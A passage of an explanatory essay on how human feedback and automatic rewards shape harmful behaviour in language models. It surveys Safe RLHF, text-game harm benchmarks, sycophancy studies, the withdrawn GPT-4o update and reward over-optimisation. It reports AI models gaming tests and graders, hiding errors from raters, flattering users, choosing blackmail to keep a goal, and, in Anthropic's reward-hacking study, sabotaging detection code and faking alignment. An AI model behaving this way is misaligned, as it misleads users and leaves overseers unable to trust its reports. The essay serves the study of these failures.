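Most of the increase in bias and loss of truthfulness came from training the model to imitate the preferred answers, while the leaks came mainly from the preference training that followed. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to be helpful also becomes more likely to comply when someone asks for the information.

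The improvement in ethics may be smaller than it looks. The ethics test asked whether each act was against human morality, and every act was, so the correct answer was always yes. On the bias test, yes was always wrong. A model that had merely become more agreeable would do better on the ethics test and worse on the bias test, which is the pattern the researchers found. They attribute the bias result to agreeableness but do not apply the same explanation to the ethics result.

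These were small, old models, and the truthfulness result conflicts with InstructGPT's. Model size may partly explain the conflict, since the smallest InstructGPT model also became slightly less truthful. Still, the experiment shows that training on a dataset with "harmless" in its name can fail to reduce several kinds of harm. The preferred answers were often poor examples of good behaviour, and an automatic detector classed 5.7 per cent of them as highly toxic, compared with 8.6 per cent of the rejected ones.

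### Asking about harm separately

Suppose someone asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is a refusal, and another is a thorough, well-organised plan. A rater who has to choose the "better" answer must weigh helpfulness against harm, and different raters will weigh them differently.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead asked raters to choose the more helpful answer without considering harm, then the more harmful one without considering helpfulness. Raters also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. The helpfulness choices trained a reward model $R$. The harm choices and the labels trained a *cost model* $C$, which gives harmful answers a score above zero and safe ones a score below zero.

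Training then has the same form as constrained reinforcement learning for simulated cars:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[C(x,y)\right]+d\le 0.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the policy's answer, and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. In practice, the program rewards the model for $R-\lambda C$ and adjusts $\lambda$ during training. While the average cost is too high, $\lambda$ rises and harmful answers lose more reward. Once the model meets the limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more. The researchers also tried seven fixed values of $\lambda$. High values made the model less helpful, low values made it less safe, and even the middle ones did worse than letting $\lambda$ change.

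Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, which had been trained to follow instructions but gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. They trained it further in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model with new prompts to find its remaining weaknesses.

The share of answers that raters called harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Raters also found the final model more helpful, so it had not become safe simply by refusing everything. Its Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means that people would prefer it to Alpaca about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness.

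These figures compare the final model with one that initially had little protection. A smaller experiment in the same paper is more useful for judging human feedback. The researchers asked raters for a single overall preference between answers from the first round, as in ordinary RLHF. Training on those preferences made the model much more helpful but improved harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did. Raters agreed with each other 62 per cent of the time on overall preference, compared with 69 per cent on helpfulness and 67 per cent on harm. Both methods used the same answers, so most of the difference probably came from what the researchers asked raters and how they used the judgements.

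The constraint limits only the average cost, so a model can satisfy it while still giving some very harmful answers. Suppose nine answers have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 8. The average is −0.1, which meets the limit when $d$ is zero. Safe RLHF also doesn't guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit on new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

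### Harmful acts in text games

A harmful answer usually causes harm only if a person acts on it. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) instead tests what an agent does. It contains 134 text games in which the agent reads a scene and chooses an action, and the choices carry labels for harms such as killing, stealing and deception. These labels don't affect the game's points, so the harms are side effects of playing for points.

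In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several agents in ten of the games. One was trained by reinforcement learning to maximise points, for 50,000 steps per game. Another was trained in the same way but lost reward when a separate classifier predicted that an action was harmful. The language model, LLaMA 2 7B, had no training on the games and chose actions based on a prompt that listed the goals. The harm figures below are scaled so that an agent picking actions at random scores 100.

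| Agent | Points (% of those available) | Ethical violations | Power-seeking | Harm to others' well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Trained on points with a harm penalty | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 104 | 101 | 98 |
| Language model told to be ethical | 12.4 | 97 | 99 | 101 |

The agent trained on points did far more harm than the language model, but this is only weak support for Liu's contrast. The language model scored and harmed about as much as the random agent, so it may have done less harm than the trained agent only because it was bad at the games. It is also unclear whether the language model was trained with human feedback, because Meta released LLaMA 2 in versions with and without RLHF, and Mujtaba and colleagues refer to theirs only as LLaMA 2 7B.

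Comparing the two agents that learned from points is more informative. Adding a penalty for harm removed about nine-tenths of the extra violations and reduced the points by only 7 per cent, so most of the harm was unnecessary for a good score. This improvement came from the penalty, not from RLHF. To find out what RLHF adds, researchers would have to train the same language model on the games with and without RLHF, and check that both versions play equally well.

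Two recent studies show why a low rate of harm can mislead in the same way. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave a language model situations where it could keep its goal only by doing something harmful, such as blackmail. They split the rate of harmful actions into two parts:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{decision})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{decision}).$$

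A harm rate of 5 per cent could mean that the model always reaches a decision and refuses 95 per cent of the time, or that it reaches a decision in only 10 per cent of runs and chooses harm in half of those. When the model worked as an agent, its low harm rates came mostly from runs in which it never reached a decision.

Çağatan and Zhao found a similar problem when they tested leading models on their grid puzzles without any extra training. In several puzzles, the models earned a high visible score but failed the hidden safety goal. In a puzzle about whether an agent lets people interrupt it, the models did well on the hidden goal, but only because they misunderstood the puzzle.

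### What does preference training add now?

To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers need to test a model just before and just after it. They can do this with Olmo 3 because the Allen Institute for AI released a copy of the model from each stage of training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests from two public benchmarks to the 7-billion-parameter versions. An AI judge then assessed whether each final answer gave real help with the request.

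| Stage | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Ordinary version after demonstrations | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Ordinary version, finished | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Reasoning version after demonstrations | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Reasoning version, finished | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Preference training with DPO and then more reinforcement learning came between the demonstrations and the finished model. The DPO stage raised the unsafe rate in both versions. The reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench, but the ordinary version was still safest before either stage.

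Latif and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without demonstrations or preference comparisons. On SORRY-Bench, the version trained on mathematics gave unsafe answers 35.1 per cent of the time and the one trained on code 25.7 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for the finished ordinary version. The model trained on demonstrations alone was slightly safer still, so this gap doesn't show that preference training made the model safer. The versions also learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of reward.

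In a much smaller experiment, *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) also found that training on demonstrations worked better than DPO alone, though adding DPO afterwards still helped. The model had only 350 million parameters and DPO training made only one pass through the preference data, so the Olmo results deserve more weight.

Olmo 3's preference data did not come from human raters, so it would be wrong to conclude from this model that human judgement makes models less safe. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), in 125,000 of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a language model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

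The first method treats the larger model's answer as better, whatever the request. This may explain part of the rise in unsafe answers. If the small model is too weak to give instructions for picking a lock and the large one gives good ones, training on that pair teaches Olmo to give the instructions. Latif and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Their figures also cover only written answers, and a model that refuses a request in writing may still carry it out. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that some models went ahead with an unsafe action in software for up to 66 per cent of the requests they had refused in chat, and *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes the same mismatch. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), training on written refusals cut harmful actions by 20 to 62 percentage points in three models, but two others stopped using their tools even for harmless requests.

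### Who gives the feedback now?

In early 2023, training a chatbot mostly meant RLHF. Lambert now describes RLHF as one stage of a longer process, after learning from demonstrations and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He writes that this stage is largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to measure, which suggests that developers no longer rely on it alone to make a model safe.

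AI models have also taken over much of the judging. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises answers according to a list of written principles. A model also replaces people in choosing which answers are less harmful. People still influence the result by writing the principles, but they don't have to read each answer.

Olmo 3 relies on AI even more heavily. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that two other AI models wrote the demonstrations for Olmo's reasoning version, about 2.3 million in total. The ordinary version added about 2.2 million more, from sources that included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The largest fall in unsafe answers therefore came from imitating AI models. OpenAI had trained some of those models with human feedback, so Olmo probably learned some human judgements indirectly.

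Olmo 3's developers have published an unusual amount about the model. Companies that sell the leading models rarely release their preference data, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of it still comes from people.

An AI judge can also bring back the problems of a hand-written reward. Latif and colleagues tried to make a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, safer with only 30 training prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the model's answers and its visible reasoning for harmful help, from 1 for none to 5 for complete help. The reward for a harmful request was

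$$r=0.75\times\frac{5-g_{\text{answer}}}{4}+0.25\times\frac{5-g_{\text{reasoning}}}{4}.$$

Suppose the model writes out full instructions for a weapon in its reasoning, then refuses in its answer. The reasoning is graded 5 and the answer 1, so the reward is 0.75 out of 1, even though anyone who reads the reasoning has the instructions. The researchers chose the weights as a simple way to emphasise the answer. A separate part of the reward encouraged helpful answers to harmless requests.

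The method reduced the measured rate of unsafe output and largely preserved the model's mathematical ability. But Claude Opus 4.8 also judged the final test, so the model may have partly learned what that judge accepts. Latif and colleagues say it is still an open question whether an independent judge would find the same improvement.

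## When does human feedback reward harmful behaviour?

A reward model is itself a proxy reward. Its score stands in for a rater's choice, which stands in for what is good. If the rater makes a mistake, a reward model that predicts the rater perfectly will reward that mistake. If the reward model mispredicts the rater's choice, the policy can earn a high score for behaviour that no rater would choose.

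Collecting more comparisons can help when a reward model predicts raters' judgments badly, but it helps much less when the raters can't see what happened or when people other than the raters are harmed.

### The robot hand in front of the camera

In 2017, OpenAI tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using only people's comparisons of video clips to guide it. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Dharna and colleagues explain that the raters saw the scene from a single viewpoint, where a fake grasp looked much like a real one. Faking a grasp was also easier, because the hand only had to be in the right place and did not need to control its fingers.

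OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. It gives no figures, but the fix makes sense because the raters had the right goal and lacked only the information to tell whether the hand had achieved it. A program with access to exact positions from the simulator would not have needed the lines.

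Someone had to notice the trick before anyone could fix it. Tricks are fairly easy to notice when a person is watching a hand on a screen, but much harder to notice when an AI agent does most of its work out of sight.

### Hidden error messages

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when raters see only part of an agent's work. In one example, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then a program that needs it, but the rater sees only a log of messages.

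The user gets 1 point if the assistant installs only the driver, 11 if it also installs the program, and −4 if it tries to install the program and fails. The assistant can also suppress error messages. A failure hidden this way is worth −5, because the user would rather know about it.

If the log mentions only the driver, the assistant may have stopped there or may have hidden a failure. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the log at the average of 1 and −5, which is −2. That is better than the −4 for a failure the rater can see. If the installation works half the time, the average values are:

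| What the assistant does | Real value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Installs the program and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs the program and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on this rater's feedback teaches the assistant to hide errors. With these numbers, hiding them gets a higher reward unless the rater is more than five-sixths sure that a log with no error messages conceals a failure.

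Distrustful raters cause a different problem. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after the driver. A rater who is 90 per cent sure that missing log output means a hidden failure values stopping at −4.4 and an attempt with visible errors at −2.5. The assistant learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because stopping would look like hiding a failure.

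Lang and colleagues prove that feedback from raters who see only a log of events can go wrong in only two ways, if the same events always produce the same log and the number of comparisons is unlimited. When the feedback selects a policy that is worse than the best one, then compared with the best policy, it leads raters to overestimate it more, gives up real value so that they underestimate it less, or does both. The result also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO).

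The researchers tried to correct the problem by including the rater's limited view in the formula that turns choices into rewards. With simulated raters, the corrected method found the best policy in three of four cases where the ordinary method had failed, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. It failed in the case shown in the table. A successful installation there produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can show that the rater objects to the suppression.

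The correction also requires the designer to know what raters believe when they see each log, which is hard outside a toy example. Giving raters more information, as the white lines did, is simpler. When full checks take a lot of effort, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few of them with many easier, partial ones.

The problem also occurs outside toy examples. Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models learned to mislead raters who had limited time or information.

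### Advice that pleases people too early

A rater who sees a whole answer still can't see what will happen to someone who follows it. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether waiting for the outcome gives better feedback.

In one experiment, researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers on three products at a time. The chatbot could see each product's price and eight features. The shopper needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask the chatbot about it. Buying a product without that feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scored 0.8.

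One chatbot learned from feedback given at the end of the conversation, and another from feedback given after a simulation had shown whether the purchase met the requirement. In both cases, a language model played the shopper and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training.

The researchers then recruited 200 people and assigned half to each chatbot. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Those who bought something then found out whether it met their requirement and decided whether to keep it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

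| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

One of the two chatbots had learned to exaggerate, for example by claiming that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. People who used it would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. Yet a company that looked only at the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

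The simulated outcome does not have to be very accurate to remove this incentive. The outcome depends on what the shopper bought, not on what the chatbot said about it, so describing a product too favourably can't improve it. A poor simulation could still teach the chatbot to give bad advice for other reasons.

The improvement carried over to general tests of hallucination, sycophancy and privacy, although the chatbots had trained only on shopping. Hindsight is one of the better-supported remedies because real people tested the result. But the training feedback did not come from real people, and the testers' purchases were imaginary. Whether a television has 8K resolution is also a single fact that a buyer can check at once, but it may take years to find out whether career advice was good, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome.

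### Why agreement earns reward

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training on preferences can increase it. If answers that endorse a user's mistake score higher on average than answers that correct it, training will at first make endorsement more common.

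Suppose a model endorses a certain mistake in 20 per cent of its answers, and each of these answers scores exactly $\Delta$ points more than a correction. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, ideal training changes the odds of endorsement to

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

If $\Delta$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, and the model endorses the mistake 65 per cent of the time. Shapira and colleagues expect little effect when the original odds are close to zero, which happens when the model assigns a high probability to the right answer whatever the user believes.

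One study tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, publicly available reward models scored 64 generated answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and correction more common on the rest. Reward models therefore gave truthful answers higher scores more often than not, but a model trained with RLHF was still more sycophantic overall than it had been before that training.

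Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias towards agreement is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, since that person already holds the belief. If so, independent raters would help, but the researchers have not tested this.

They propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example above, setting $\lambda$ to 1 would return endorsement to 20 per cent. They prove that a penalty of the right size prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. They did not train a model this way, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty made the selected answers less sycophantic.

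Penalising a model for agreeing with false beliefs requires a program that can detect such agreement. This can be hard to detect because people often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a model can endorse a belief just by leaving out the evidence against it. A model trained hard against an unreliable detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

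On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users can press after an answer. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had earlier blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so the buttons are a likely cause but probably not the only one.

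Some of OpenAI's expert testers had also warned before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the automatic tests looked good and the users who tried the update liked it. The testers' doubts and the users' approval were both human feedback, but OpenAI acted on the users' approval, which was easier to count.

None of the tests required for release had measured sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add tests that did, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings were good. The changes are sensible, but the announcement came too soon to show whether they worked.

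This is a well-documented case in which human feedback contributed to harmful behaviour in a product in public use. OpenAI did not report whether anyone acted on the model's encouragement or what harm followed.

### How common is sycophancy?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or were planning to do. On general requests for advice, people approved in 39 per cent of cases, and the models' approval rate was 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts where other readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

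A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying about when a document was sent or forging a supervisor's signature. The models approved of the act in 47 per cent of the replies that took a clear position. The study included GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 family, and newer models may behave differently.

Cheng's group then ran experiments in which people received either sycophantic or more critical advice about a conflict. Participants thought the sycophantic advice was better, trusted its source more and were more willing to use it again. They rated the two kinds of advice as about equally objective, so they may not have noticed the flattery, according to Fortune (2026).

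The experiments show that a company which trained a model on such ratings would be rewarding sycophancy, but they do not show that RLHF made these 11 models sycophantic. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI did not reduce its influence on them, so labelling AI advice is unlikely to solve the problem.

### How much optimisation is too much?

Even if raters judge correctly, a reward model predicts their choices imperfectly. *Over-optimisation* means training against a reward model past the point where real quality starts to fall, even though the model's score keeps rising. This happened to the Atari agents trained on frozen reward models.

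*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens in language models. Having people judge all the answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models.

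They did this either with reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n*, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The true quality followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

$R$ is the improvement in true quality over the original model. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and reward model. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how strongly over-optimisation then reduces it.

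Suppose $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25 for best-of-n:

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Improvement in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The answer with the highest predicted score out of 60,000 is worse, on average, than the one with the highest predicted score out of ten. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for this best-of-n selection using results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000.

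Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It could prevent a decline in quality, but it did not raise the highest quality training could reach.

The same problem occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for a preference for long answers did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

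Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that training may use, the best possible improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}.$$

The number of comparisons limits how good an answer a method can identify, because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers. In the paper's simplified model, the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another, so no method can tell which of the answers that were not compared are good. Even the best of $2M$ answers improves only slowly as $M$ grows, just as the tallest person in a crowd of a million is not much taller than the tallest in a crowd of a thousand.

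Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles $\ln M$. This raises the best possible improvement by only about 41 per cent. It also justifies twice as much KL divergence, but allowing more than that risks over-optimisation. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

The experiments by Gao's and Aouad's groups used a model's score as the measure of true quality. The results therefore show the loss from a reward model predicting its rater badly, and human raters' own mistakes add to that loss. A lower score also means a worse answer, not necessarily a dangerous one.

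### Can an accurate reward model produce a bad policy?

A designer can usefully test the reward model on new comparisons and start training only if its error is low, but a low average error does not guarantee a good policy.

Suppose a harmful answer makes up a fraction $q$ of the test data, and the reward model is exactly right about every other answer. If it overrates the harmful one by $\varepsilon/q$ points, its average error is only

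$$q\times\frac{\varepsilon}{q}=\varepsilon.$$

If $q$ is one in a million and the average error is 0.001, the reward model can overrate the harmful answer by 1,000 points. A policy that maximises the score will then give that answer every time. This can happen however small the average error is, if $q$ is small enough.

A KL penalty would prevent it only if $\beta$ were very large. A model that always gives an answer the original model gives once in a million attempts loses only about 13.8$\beta$ points.

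If none of the reward model's scores is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the answer that training selects can be at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, because the model can overrate the selected answer by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by at most $\varepsilon$. But nobody can check every possible answer to confirm this bound, and training tends to select the rare answers that the test data missed.

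Aouad and colleagues describe a related 2023 proof for RLHF by Zhu and colleagues. When rewards have a simple linear form, the usual estimate approaches the true reward as comparisons accumulate, but a policy trained on that estimate can still fail. Training on a *pessimistic* estimate, which lowers the reward for answers with little data, leads to a good policy if the comparisons cover enough of the relevant answers.

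A practical way to be pessimistic is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. If three models give a strange answer 5, 1 and −2 points, the policy receives −2. Aouad and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which pessimism or groups of reward models reduced the damage from over-optimisation. Using the lowest score works when the models make different mistakes. If the raters all liked the same flattery, every model will score it highly, and even the lowest score will be too high.

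Collecting new comparisons during training can also help, as it did in Atari, provided that raters recognise the harm.

### Harm to people who give no feedback

Sometimes a response gives the user what they want but harms someone else. In Cheng's experiments, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who had the sycophantic version were afterwards about 25 per cent more convinced they were right, and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants read a single reply about an imaginary conflict.

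The other person in the conflict does not get the apology but cannot rate the chatbot. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that, of the two chatbots, the sycophantic one was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so its advice gave users little reason to think about that person.

The study measured what people intended to do, and the participants may have apologised later. But the incentive is the same when there is more at stake. A shop owner would probably give the highest rating to a pricing assistant that organised a profitable cartel, and the customers who overpaid would have no say in its training.

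Several other remedies would not help with this. Hindsight only lets the user judge how things turned out for them, and someone who has got away with treating a friend badly may be just as satisfied a month later. A more accurate reward model would predict the user's approval better and so reward the behaviour more reliably.

Feedback from people other than the user could help. The critical advice in Cheng's experiments with imaginary conflicts followed the judgement of outsiders, and the people who read it were more willing to make amends. However, the researchers wrote or selected that advice and did not train a model on outsiders' ratings. The closest evidence from training is the experiment by Dai and colleagues, in which hired raters judged harm separately from helpfulness and the model became much less harmful. Those raters worked from a list of harms and could not ask the people an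 answer might affect.

A company that uses outsiders' judgements may also lose some of its users' goodwill. In two of Cheng's experiments, participants rated the sycophantic advice about 9 per cent higher in quality than the critical advice.

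## What happens when models are trained on both human feedback and automatic rewards?

A model trained on both tends to act as people prefer in conversation, but when it writes code or operates a computer, it may still do whatever earns the automatic reward. An *automatic reward* comes from a program, such as one that runs software tests or compares an answer with a known solution. Nobody rates the result, so the people a task affects have even less say in how the model behaves than they do with a chatbot trained on users' ratings.

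In one experiment at Anthropic, a model learned bad habits by cheating on coding tests, and human feedback on ordinary chats failed to remove those habits. AI agents also harmed outsiders in 2026, but the evidence that their training rewards caused the harm is much weaker.

### Why laboratories went back to programmed rewards

Few raters can tell whether a long proof or a program of several thousand lines is correct, and those who can may need hours. A computer can run a set of tests in seconds and repeat this millions of times.

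A program that checks answers is also harder to exploit than a reward model. If the answer to a sum is 42, the program won't reward 41, however confidently the response is written. DeepSeek (2025), a Chinese AI company, explained in *DeepSeek-R1* that it avoided neural reward models when it trained a model to reason, because the model might learn to exploit them.

When models are trained to use computers, a program usually checks the result, such as whether a file exists or a form has gone through. As with older hand-written rewards, a model may pass the check without doing the task as intended. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers began to run into this problem, known as reward hacking, as they turned to reinforcement learning for complex work such as software development.

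Suppose an agent has to repair a function and earns 1 point if the function passes five tests. An honest attempt passes 60 per cent of the time, for an expected reward of 0.6. Copying the five expected answers into the code always passes, for a reward of 1. The user wanted a function that also handles other inputs, but the reward depends only on the five tests.

Extra tests that the agent can't see would catch this trick, but not an agent that frees disk space by deleting a colleague's files, because a check that measures only free space would give that full reward.

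### Can feedback on chats change behaviour elsewhere?

In simplified form, training on both kinds of reward looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi)=(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{chats}}\left[r_{\text{human}}\right]+w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[r_{\text{auto}}\right],$$

where $r_{\text{human}}$ comes from a reward model, $r_{\text{auto}}$ comes from a program, and $w$ is the share of training spent on tasks. If the model can tell a chat from a coding task, it can maximise the two parts separately. The best policy for coding is then the same whether $w$ is 0.1 or 0.9, so adding more human feedback on chats would not make cheating on the tests any less rewarding.

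In practice, the same network learns from both human feedback and automatic rewards, so what it learns from one kind of prompt can affect how it responds to the other. Honesty learned in chats could carry over to coding, but cheating learned in coding could also carry over to everything else.

### Anthropic's experiment

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They started with a model that had only learned to predict text and told it about ways to cheat on coding tests, either through extra training documents or in its instructions. One trick was to end the program early so that the tests registered as passed. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks where the tricks worked.

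The model learned to cheat on the coding tasks, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. It cooperated with people who had malicious aims, reasoned about harmful goals of its own, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time, although the coding tasks had never rewarded sabotage.

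The team then trained the model with RLHF on chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled chats, but it was still misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to complete a job in many steps. A company that tested the model only in chats would have concluded that the training had fixed the misalignment.

Two of the three remedies that worked were preventing the model from cheating and using more varied prompts for RLHF. The success of the first is also good evidence that the cheating caused the wider misbehaviour. The success of the second suggests that the narrow range of situations in which the model had received human feedback was more of a problem than the feedback itself.

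The third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds a line to the training instructions saying that cheating is acceptable. The model went on cheating in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that a model which cheats with permission does not learn to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. The tests still need fixing, because the model is still cheating instead of doing the work.

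The researchers gave the model knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks where they would work, so the experiment shows what such training can do, not how often this happens in a normal production run. Later evidence on how far cheating spreads is mixed. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models trained on mild cheats went on to cheat in ways that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. But in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit had trouble getting reinforcement learning to produce cheating at all. They suspect that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models readily carry cheating over from one problem to another, but Alibaba's Qwen 3 models don't.

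### Learning what the grader wants

A model may learn a particular trick for getting reward, or it may learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research call the second, more general tendency *reward-seeking*. In one of their examples, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number.

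Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developer behave identically whenever the two want the same thing. The researchers therefore made them disagree:

1. They took two copies of a model and invented thousands of documents for each, such as news articles and internal memos.
2. They trained one copy on documents in which the grader rewards coding style A and users prefer style B. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences.
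3. They gave both copies the same ordinary coding tasks and counted how often each used style A.

If $R$ is the share of answers in style A, the measure is

$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader: A, users: B})-R(\text{grader: B, users: A}).$$

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows users, and 0 for one that ignores both. When averaging across tasks, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that they wouldn't miss an effect on a style that was already very common or very rare. The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI responded, so the model could not copy an example.

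Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may then realise it is being tested. Some models chose the user's preference because they thought a grader would reward that choice.

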